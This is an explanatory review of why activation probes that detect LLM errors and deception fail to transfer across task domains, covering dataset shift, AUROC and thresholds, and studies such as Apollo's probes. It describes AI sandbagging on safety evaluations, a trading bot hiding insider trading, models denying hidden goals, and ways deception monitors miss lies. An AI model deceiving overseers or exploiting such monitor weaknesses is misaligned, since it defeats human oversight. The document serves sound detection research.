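# Why internal detectors of AI errors and deception fail across task domains

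## Internal detectors, domains and transfer

Before a language model produces a word, it computes many numbers, some of which differ between right and wrong answers or between honest and deceptive ones. An internal detector is a classifier that uses these numbers to score how likely an answer is to be wrong or deceptive. Most internal detectors are probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers that researchers train on labeled examples.

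Probes are attractive mainly because they add very little computation to what the model has already done. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks using less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need to check the same requests. Google now runs such probes in Gemini. The researchers also found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Software engineers have often encountered this kind of failure since the 2000s when using one program's bug records to predict bugs in another.

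### How a model produces activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

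$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the layer's input, $h'_\ell$ is that input plus the output of attention, and $h_\ell$ is the layer's output. This running sum is usually called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

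The vectors along the way are the activations. There is one for each layer and each token, so a 200-token answer from a model with 40 layers leaves 8,000 of them, and whoever builds a detector has to choose which to read. The choice matters because information flows only forwards: an activation from the end of the question cannot reflect what the answer turned out to be. (Some detectors look instead at circuits, the sets of components that together carry out one computation, and at graphs that trace influence through them.)

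### Where the labels come from

Wrong answers are simple to label. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions with known answers, let it reply at any length, and labelled each reply correct or incorrect according to whether it matched the known answer. They dropped refusals. The labels apply only to the model that gave the replies, since another model gets different questions wrong.

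Deception is harder, because a false statement need not be a lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by comparing what a model states with what it believes. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it is lying if its statement contradicts its belief and is meant to mislead. "Belief" here means the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. The researchers first put the model under pressure, for instance by having it write a press statement for someone with an interest in the false version, and then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also asked two indirect questions. If the neutral answers disagreed, they counted the model as having no belief. A second language model classified all the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples, which leaves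 roughly one label in seven open to dispute.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) label "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the conversation establishes the fact, as when a tool has just returned a result that the model then misreports; the model says one thing under pressure and another once the pressure is gone; or its training required it to learn the fact. The first kind is by far the easiest to collect in bulk, and it underlies their dataset of 163,016 transcripts. For about three quarters of these, they took existing conversations, added a follow-up question such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, and wrote in a yes or a no. That reply is a falsehood if it is "no" after an honest answer or "yes" after a dishonest one.

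*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a quite different method, based on paired instructions. The researchers gave the model the same factual sentence twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They supplied the sentence as though the model had written it, and discarded the last five tokens so that the activations stop before the words that make the sentence true or false ("The blue whale is the..."). The label records only which instruction the model received, not whether anyone lied.

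These recipes produce datasets that label different things under names like "honesty" or "truthfulness". When a probe trained on one dataset does badly on another, the probe may have failed to transfer, or the two datasets may label different behaviours. It is often hard to tell which.

### Fitting a linear probe

The standard probe is a logistic regression. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write it as

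$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $h$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers.
- $y$ is the label, with 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest (for an error detector, 1 for wrong and 0 for right).
- $w$ is a vector of $d$ weights, one for each number in $h$, and $w^\top h$ is the sum of the products of each weight with its number.
- $b$ is the bias, a single number that moves all scores up or down together.
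- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

For a two-dimensional example, let $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -0.5$ and $h = (1, 0.5)$. Then $w^\top h + b = 2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the probe gives this response about a 73% chance of being deceptive.

Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that give known deceptive examples high scores and known honest ones low scores. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$ for a deceptive example and $-\ln(1-p)$ for an honest one, where $p$ is the probe's output. The penalty for the response above is 0.31 if it was deceptive and 1.31 if it was honest. An optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the total penalty over all training examples stops falling. A response has many tokens, so builders commonly average either the activations before scoring or the scores afterwards.

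Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far $h$ lies along it. An even simpler way to get such a direction is to subtract the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. Moustafa and colleagues also test this version, which they call a mass-mean probe.

The training data often don't determine the direction well. Natarajan and colleagues trained on about 200 facts, each under two instructions, so they had about 400 examples to fit several thousand weights. With so few examples, many directions can separate the two classes perfectly, and the procedure picks one by penalising large weights. The training set doesn't show which of those directions would also work on other material. Barez and colleagues caution that an accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it, and that the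 probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the label. Whether the model uses the information hardly matters for an alarm, but a probe that has learned a correlate of the label is a serious problem.

### AUROC and the false positive rate

Most studies of probes report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two deceptive responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three honest scores and the 0.4 is higher than two of them, so the detector ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones. Orgad and colleagues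 trained probes to detect wrong trivia answers from the model Mistral-7b-instruct. A probe at the last token of the reply reached 0.71, and one at the token that carries the answer ("Hartford", when the question is the capital of Connecticut) reached 0.85.

To raise an alarm, a detector also needs a threshold, which its builders choose separately from the weights. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. With the five scores above and a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 0.9 and 0.6, so recall is one half and the false positive rate is one third. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the false positive and leaves recall at one half. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector flags every harmful case, and the false positive rate is again one third.

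AUROC does not measure any of this. If every score in the example is halved, the AUROC is still 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 now detects nothing. Something similar happened on one of the test sets that Moustafa and colleagues used, where a harmful context leads a model to give multiple-choice answers it does not believe. The logistic probe and the mass-mean probe had nearly the same AUROC, 0.64 and 0.62, but at the default threshold of 0.5 the logistic probe detected 96% of the lies and the mass-mean probe detected none.

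### Domains, source and target

A domain is a kind of task or situation with its own distribution of inputs, such as arithmetic, trivia, role play, or coding with tools. The source is the domain a detector learned from, and the target is the domain where someone applies it. Transfer is performance on a target that contributed nothing to the training data, and it can be far lower than performance on the source. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each of ten deception datasets and tested it on the rest of the same dataset. Nine of the ten probes scored an AUROC of at least 0.993. A single probe trained on the paired instructions averaged 0.689 over the same ten datasets.

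The boundary between domains is partly a matter of judgement. The shift that troubled Kramár and colleagues most was between short and long prompts on the same topic, cyberattacks.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a domain by the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. For a probe, $x$ is the activation. One can split the joint distribution in two ways,

$$P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

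where $P(x)$ says how common each input is, $P(y)$ how common each label is, and $P(y \mid x)$ how likely each label is for a given input. The paper *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions of three kinds of shift, each with one part that changes and one that stays put.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, when a probe trained on one-line trivia answers is applied to long coding sessions, the activations lie in regions where the probe had few or no training examples. This does no harm if the probe's rule is correct everywhere, but a linear boundary is usually an approximation that holds near the training data, and the true boundary may curve farther away.

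Base-rate shift, also known as prior probability shift, label shift or prevalence shift, changes $P(y)$ and leaves $P(x \mid y)$ alone. Lies look the same as before; there are just more or fewer of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced their dataset exactly, half falsehoods and half not, whereas a model in ordinary use might deceive once in a thousand responses. This is the one shift with an exact remedy. By Bayes' rule,

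$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)} \cdot \frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}$$

and only the last factor has moved. The logarithm of the left-hand side is what $w^\top h + b$ estimates, so it is enough to change $b$. Going from one in two to one in a thousand lowers it by $\ln 999$, about 6.9. The weights stay as they are, and so does the AUROC. One has to know the new rate, of course, and for deception nobody does.

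In concept shift, the most troublesome kind, the inputs are the same but $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so what counted as deceptive in the source is honest in the target. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which takes its definition from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), gives the example of a pattern of patches on a chest X-ray that radiologists would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but that might mean COVID-19 after 2020. For a deception probe, the obvious case is role play. A model playing a con man in a story the user asked for says false things on purpose, much as it does in a training set of instructed lies, but it deceives nobody. Natarajan and colleagues note that paired-instruction probes often flag fiction and role play.

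Whether role play is concept shift depends on the activations. If a performed lie and a real one produced identical activations, no classifier of activations could label both correctly. If the activations differ in a way the probe never learned to use, a better probe could tell them apart. The kind of shift therefore depends on whether $x$ is the text or the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two models, only one of which had a particular hidden goal, and both denied having it. For a monitor that reads only text, the two denials are the same input with opposite labels, which is a clear case of concept shift. A probe on the activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

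Defining concept shift as "the same input with a different label" presupposes that source and target share inputs, but in a space of several thousand dimensions two domains may hardly overlap. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of concept shift break down in that case. It proposes matching source points with target points by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, and comparing labels across the matched pairs. When a probe fails on a new domain, researchers often cannot tell from the failure alone whether the rule has changed or the probe never had the right rule for inputs in that domain.

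### Defect prediction

Software engineers met the same difficulty with much smaller vectors. A defect predictor is a classifier that marks the parts of a program likely to contain bugs, so that testers can spend their limited time there. Nam and Kim (2015) describe the usual set-up in *Heterogeneous Defect Prediction*. Each example is a source file, a class or a function. Its features are code metrics, such as the number of lines or McCabe's cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of separate paths through the code), and sometimes process metrics from the record of past changes. Its label, buggy or clean, comes from the project's bug reports and fixes. Like a probe, a defect predictor assigns a yes-or-no label to a vector, but the vectors in the datasets they collected have between 20 and 61 metrics, while a probe's input has thousands of numbers.

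A software project with a few years of history can train a defect predictor on its own past data, which is called within-project prediction. A new project can compute metrics from its code, but nobody yet knows where the bugs are, so it has to borrow labelled data from other projects. This is called cross-project defect prediction. *A systematic mapping study on cross-project defect prediction* (Herbold, 2017) formally defines the task as one where the learner receives metrics and labels for a set of candidate products, but only metrics for the target. Someone who deploys a probe on a new kind of task is in much the same position, because they can collect as many activations as they want but have no labels.

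Among the 28 datasets that Nam and Kim used, the share of buggy examples ranges from under 4% in an early version of Camel to 75% in a version of Velocity, both open-source Java projects. Turhan (2011), in *On the dataset shift problem in software engineering prediction models*, argued that such differences between projects could explain why studies of defect prediction contradicted one another. Turhan sorted the differences into six kinds, following a chapter by Amos Storkey in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). The right-hand column below gives a counterpart of each kind for a deception probe.

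| Turhan's kind of shift | In software prediction | For a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | New projects are larger than any in the company's records | Transcripts are longer than any in the training set |
| Prior probability shift | Better testing makes faults rarer | The model lies less often in use than in the training set |
| Sample selection bias | Companies that keep defect records are better run than most | Training lies come from models under orders to lie |
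| Imbalanced data | Faulty modules are few, so researchers oversample them | Lies are few, so researchers balance the training set |
| Domain shift | Two teams count lines of code differently | Activations come from a different layer or token position |
| Source component shift | The data mix several companies in changing proportions | The data mix several kinds of lying in changing proportions |

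The first two rows are covariate shift and base-rate shift under their statistical names. The next two describe ways a training set can come to differ from the world, and Turhan notes that correcting for imbalance introduces a base-rate shift. "Domain shift" here means only a change in how the same thing is measured, not any move to a new domain. Anyone who pools data from several domains has to expect source component shift. The list omits concept shift. Turhan allows that the list may be incomplete, and the omission is perhaps natural in a field where what counts as a bug is the same in every project, but probe builders can't assume that what counts as a lie is the same in every domain.

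### What "retrained" could mean

Whether a detector must be retrained for each domain depends on what "retrained" means, because people use the word for three different jobs.

The most thorough option is to collect labelled examples in the target domain and fit a new $w$ and $b$. This produces a separate detector for that domain, the counterpart of within-project prediction. Fitting a logistic regression takes little computing, but labelling is laborious because someone has to find or provoke deception in every new domain and establish what the model believed each time.

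Changing the detector's threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, takes much less work than retraining its weights. It requires no examples of deception. Developers can run the detector on 1,000 harmless transcripts from the target domain and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, which gives a false positive rate of 1% on those transcripts. A new threshold helps only if the detector still ranks deceptive cases above honest ones, so no threshold is useful when the AUROC is near 0.5.

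One can also add examples from the target domain to a shared training set and refit a single detector on all of it. Herbold's survey calls the equivalent in software mixed-project prediction, and distinguishes it from strict cross-project prediction, which excludes all data from the target project, including its older versions. The shared detector gets new weights too, but it uses the same ones for every domain, so improving it on role play could make it worse on trivia.

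Base-rate shift requires only a new threshold. Under covariate shift, a shared training set can be sufficient if the probe is flexible enough to express a single rule that holds in all the domains. Under true concept shift, no such rule exists, so each domain needs its own weights or the detector needs an additional input that identifies the domain.

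## Probes for wrong answers, moved between tasks

Orgad and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether a probe for wrong answers still works when the task changes. They used four models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b) and ten datasets. Three datasets require recall of facts: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, and a set of questions about who played which film role. Two supply documents to answer from, and three test common sense, for instance by asking which noun a pronoun refers to. The last two are a set of maths word problems and a set of film reviews that the model has to label positive or negative.

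The probes did well on the datasets they were trained on. For Mistral-7b-instruct, probes at the last token of the answer itself had AUROCs from 0.75 (HotpotQA with documents) to 0.97 (film reviews). When probes from each dataset were tested on the others, most scores were above 0.5.

These transfer scores overstate how well the probes would work on a target task without labels. For each target, the researchers used the layer and token that worked best on that target, which requires labels to identify. They also reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a probe that ranks answers backwards on the target counts as a success. This is a fair way to test whether two tasks share any information about errors, but someone running a monitor without target labels can't tell that its scores need reversing.

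### The model's own confidence

A simpler detector accounts for most of the remaining transfer. Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every candidate. The lowest logit among an answer's tokens is a crude measure of the model's confidence that needs no training or labels. Orgad and colleagues subtracted this measure's AUROC from that of the transferred probes and found little difference. The probes beat it mainly when the training and test datasets both involved fact recall or both involved common sense. The researchers concluded that models have separate, "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness, and that earlier studies may have overstated transfer by leaving out this comparison.

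For Mistral-7b-instruct, the lowest-logit baseline scored 0.87 on film reviews and 0.75 on TriviaQA, but only 0.48 and 0.54 on two of the common-sense datasets. A transferred probe can beat the baseline on those two by doing slightly better than chance, so success among common-sense tasks is weaker evidence of transfer than success among fact-recall tasks.

A model's confidence can detect wrong answers about as well as a probe even when the task stays the same. With the base version of Mistral-7b on TriviaQA, the lowest token probability in the answer scored 0.85 and the best probe 0.84. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that confidence beat probes in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters, by as much as 0.157 AUROC. Those probes used only the first few token positions, while Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the answer itself. A probe can still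 be useful because it can give a warning before the model writes anything.

### Seven tasks and their directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) examined probe weights to find out why probes fail when moved between tasks. A language model judged whether answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B were correct, and linear probes were trained on the activation at the end of each answer. The seven datasets were Natural Questions and SimpleQA (general questions), TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions with a passage to read), BioASQ (biology), SVAMP (simple arithmetic) and GSM8K (harder maths word problems).

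Probes transferred well among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, even though only TriviaQA included passages. They transferred poorly to and from the biology set and the two maths sets. The biology questions also ask for facts, so probes do not necessarily transfer between tasks just because both require recalling facts.

To compare two probes, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of their weight vectors,

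$$\cos(w_1, w_2) = \frac{w_1^\top w_2}{\lVert w_1 \rVert\,\lVert w_2 \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite ways. Most pairs were below 0.5. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, were above 0.7. Over all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59, so cosine accounts for about a third of the variation. Azizian and colleagues call the difference in direction the cause of the failures, which is more than a correlation of this size can establish.

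They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes most weights to exactly zero. The nonzero weights show which of the activation's 3,584 numbers a probe uses. The sparse probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones, but most pairs shared less than 15% of the numbers they used, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. This suggests that probes trained on different tasks may measure different things. However, if several numbers carry the same information, the penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily, so two sparse probes can use different numbers to measure the same thing.

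A two-dimensional map of the activations showed a similar pattern. The tasks formed separate clusters, and right and wrong answers differed little compared with the tasks. This is covariate shift, as described in the previous section, but it cannot explain a low AUROC by itself, because moving a whole cluster changes every score in it by the same amount and preserves their ranking. For the ranking to fail, right and wrong answers in the new task must also differ in a direction other than the one the probe learned.

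Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. The researchers trained a probe on six datasets, tested it on the seventh, and found substantial losses in every case compared with a probe trained on the target. A more flexible detector, which used a learned gate to choose among 16 small nonlinear probes, did no better than a linear probe on the same six datasets. They then tried building the target's direction out of the other six,

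$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i w_i$$

with the coefficients $\alpha_i$ fitted to labelled examples from the target. This also fell short, so part of the target's direction lies outside anything the other six can produce. It would be surprising if six directions did span what a seventh task needs in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets, including the target, performed only slightly worse than seven separate probes. If the tasks had required contradictory rules, as in true concept shift, no single weight vector could have worked for all of them. It is more likely that labels from six tasks don't show which direction the seventh needs. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that truth directions range from general to domain-specific.

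*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) supports the view that the information is present but the probe's direction is wrong. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, while probes fitted to each of those datasets scored between 0.61 and 0.96. Joint training on three datasets improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested. This is compatible with the losses that Azizian and colleagues found, since a jointly trained probe can transfer better than a single-task probe and still fall short of one trained on the target task.

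### Low cosine, good transfer

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from three question sets in five models with between one and eight billion parameters. The sets were ARC-Challenge (school science), high-school biology from the exam collection MMLU, and TruthfulQA. Each direction was the average activation for the correct options minus the average for the wrong ones, over 50 multiple-choice questions. In three of the models, every cosine between these directions was below 0.17. The other two, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, had partial alignment, with cosines up to 0.31.

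They then used the ARC direction to answer questions in other datasets, choosing the option that scored highest along it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the option with the highest average log-probability per token.

| Target | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (source) | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
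| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The losses on HellaSwag and the large gains from TruthfulQA's own direction fit the idea that separate tasks have separate directions, but the biology results do not. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions are almost perpendicular, yet the ARC direction improved accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while biology's own direction gave no gain. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small biology sample of 10 to 30 questions. A sample that small also makes the cosine between the two directions unreliable. A direction estimated from a few noisy examples points partly at random, and random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions have a typical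 cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03 for this model. A low cosine may therefore mean that one of the directions is badly estimated.

Even well-estimated directions can have a low cosine and transfer well. Suppose that the target's right and wrong answers have bell-shaped score distributions with the same standard deviation $s$, and let $\Delta$ be the vector between the two classes' average activations. The difference between a random score from each class then has mean $w^\top\Delta$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, so

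$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \Delta}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the ARC direction applied to ARC itself in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the gap between the averages was 0.034 and the standard deviation about 0.048. The formula gives 0.69, and the measured value was 0.693. A source probe can capture only a small part of $\Delta$ and still rank answers well, provided that the target's activations vary little along its direction.

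Both $\Delta$ and $s$ are properties of the target, so transfer can work in one direction and fail in the other, even though the cosine between two probes is the same both ways. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives an example, using probes that predict the result of a model's check of its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, but a probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.587 on MNLI. The cosine between the two probes was 0.132.

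### Difficulty, depth and wording

Tasks differ in how much computation they require as well as in subject. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varies the amount of computation while keeping the subject fixed. The easiest statements place one city in one country. Harder versions add a negation, join two facts, or count how many cities in a list are in a given country. A separate series uses sums with one, two or three operations. The probes classify statements supplied by the researchers rather than the model's own answers, so the results bear only indirectly on error detection.

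In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes could separate true from false statements about single facts in early layers, but could do so for arithmetic only in much later ones. No single layer was best for every kind of statement. High scores at early layers could also be misleading, because between layers 4 and 10 a probe trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The scoring rule of Orgad and colleagues, which takes the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, would have counted the early-layer result as nearly perfect transfer.

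The probes were less reliable on counting tasks with more than two cities. Probes trained and tested on lists of the same length scored about 1.0 with two cities, lower with three, and about 0.75 with five. Probes trained on lists of two cities and tested on lists of five scored about 0.6. The study did not test whether the model could count the cities correctly, so it is unclear how much of the drop is a failure of the probes. If the model never computed whether a statement was true, its activations would not contain an answer for a probe to detect.

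Changing the prompt also had a large effect. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. Probes trained on arithmetic with this question transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, which they had not done without it. But probes trained without the question did poorly on many of the activations the model produced with it.

### Shorter moves

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much more encouraging results for probes trained on simple true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventors. The probes failed on negated statements for all six subjects in Llama-2-7B, but for none in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the most capable of the eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on MMLU and TriviaQA questions, and on questions and summaries based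 on a supplied text. They did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU. This resembles the biology result of Armstrong and colleagues, and suggests that clean training examples can sometimes matter more than examples from the right domain.

Bao and colleagues count a probe as successful on the logical tests if its AUROC is above 0.5, which is too low a standard for a monitor. A practical test on TriviaQA is a better measure of the probes' value. The model answered each question 20 times, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. It therefore rejected only about 35% of the wrong answers, along with 7% of the correct ones. The results show that some of the signal transfers, but a monitor that misses about two-thirds of errors could not be trusted on its own.

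Probes transfer better between tasks that use the same underlying computation. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on plain sums reached up to 85% accuracy on the arithmetic steps in GSM8K solutions. Probes in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) transferred both ways between GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench, and beat every baseline. By contrast, a direction trained on TriviaQA in *No Answer Needed* (2025) performed near chance on GSM8K, although it worked on questions about cities, notable people and simple calculations.

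The strongest evidence for a detector that needs no refitting comes from a very narrow task. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave models eight pairs of a noun and an action, followed by distracting text, and asked which action belonged to one of the nouns. Their probe reads the correct action from the activations rather than looking for signs of error, and the detector compares that action with the one the model names. The detector's score is the probe's confidence, made negative if the two actions differ. Across 16 models, this score beat the model's own confidence by 0.079 AUROC on average, whereas the probe's confidence without the comparison added almost nothing.

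Ravulapalli and colleagues froze the probe for each of six models, then changed the vocabulary, the distracting prose or the amount of interference. The detector kept its advantage in all six models under each change, and that advantage averaged 0.100, compared with 0.120 on the original material. When they combined two changes, the advantage disappeared in one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, where it had been small from the start. Comparing a decoded answer with the output may well be more robust than learning what errors look like, but it requires a probe that can decode the answer, which here was a single word from a known list.

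### Longer moves

When the tasks differ more, probes on recent models transfer no better than the early ones did. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) tested Gemma-3 on medical questions and on questions whose answers appear in a supplied text. Probes trained on the text-based questions scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on questions of the same kind. Probes trained on medical questions averaged 0.50 on text-based ones, which is chance, but individual datasets ranged from 0.36, where the ranking was partly reversed, to 0.58. Probes moved from text-based to medical questions averaged 0.49.

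Probes often transfer between kinds of reasoning, but weakly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that separate "recovering" from failed states in a model's written reasoning on 25 tasks. In 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, a probe trained on one task scored above chance on the other. Scores in the two models averaged 0.71 and 0.67 between tasks of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 between tasks of different types. Transfer to and from arithmetic was among the weakest.

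How well a probe transfers also depends on the model, so a result from one model family is a poor guide to another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Llama probes beat always guessing the more common label by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and 15.2 points on other datasets. Gemma and Qwen probes did worse than that guess on other datasets.

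Tasks can also differ in answer format, and few studies isolate the effect of this difference. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to pick one. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answers and 46.7% if a correct answer were picked whenever the five included one. They attribute the poor result to the move from short options to free text, but the subject also changed from science to trivia.

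These experiments vary the wording, subject, difficulty, required skill and format, nearly always with answers that are short and easy to check. None of them trains a probe on trivia and tests it in a long coding session with tools, which would be a much larger change than most of those that already made probes fail. Most of the models are also small. Orgad, Azizian, Poulis, Armstrong and their colleagues all used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Bao and colleagues found that more capable models handle negation better, but it is still unclear whether probes would also transfer better between tasks in larger models.

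## Deception detectors, moved between kinds of lying

An early test of deception probes gave better results than most of the error probes above, and in a much larger model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two training sets. One uses paired instructions, a method that Natarajan and colleagues later varied, and the other consists of responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

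Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on more realistic deception. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip, against company policy, and hides this from its boss. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. AUROCs on the evaluation datasets were between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

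In a replication at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from the individual token scores of all the chat responses pooled together. Long responses therefore counted for more than short ones, and the share of responses above the threshold was not necessarily the intended 1%. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the averages, the probe caught 73.2% of role-playing lies instead of 96%. The mistake does not affect the AUROCs.

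### Smaller models and reversed rankings

Probes perform much worse on Apollo's transcripts in smaller models. In five Llama and Gemma models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, probes trained on one of three datasets (role play, insider trading or sandbagging) had average AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91 on other examples from the same dataset. On the other two datasets, their average AUROC was 0.468 across 30 transfers, 11 of which were below 0.5. In all five models, probes trained on role play usually gave sandbagging responses lower scores than honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

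Multiplying a reversed detector's scores by −1 turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$, so 0.157 becomes 0.843. But as with the error probes, unlabelled scores aren't enough to detect the reversal, because the same spread could have the deceptive cases at the top or at the bottom. A few dozen labelled examples would probably be enough, since the only question is whether the scores are reversed. However, those examples have to include real cases of the new kind of deception, and transfer is wanted because nobody has them. Flipping the scores would also spoil the ranking of any other kind of lie that the probe had been getting right.

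These results don't refute those from the 70B model, whose published AUROCs can be recomputed exactly from Apollo's released scores. The 70B model wrote all of the text and the small models only read it, so the label "deceptive" describes the 70B model's decision, sometimes about questions the small model might not have been able to answer. The role-playing set has only 84 honest dialogues. The small-model probes also averaged activations over the whole response, including written reasoning that Apollo had left out. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe trained on role play and tested on sandbagging had an AUROC of 0.221 when it averaged the whole response and 0.577 when it averaged only the last four tokens.

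Even a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has the information a probe needs to detect deception across datasets, according to Yoo and Skapars (2026) in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They restricted the probe's input to a few principal components, which are the directions along which the training activations vary most. With the right components, a probe trained on one dataset did nearly as well on another as a probe trained there. An ordinary probe had access to the same components but put its weight on others. A language model picked out some of the right components by reading examples of what each one responds to, which closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging.

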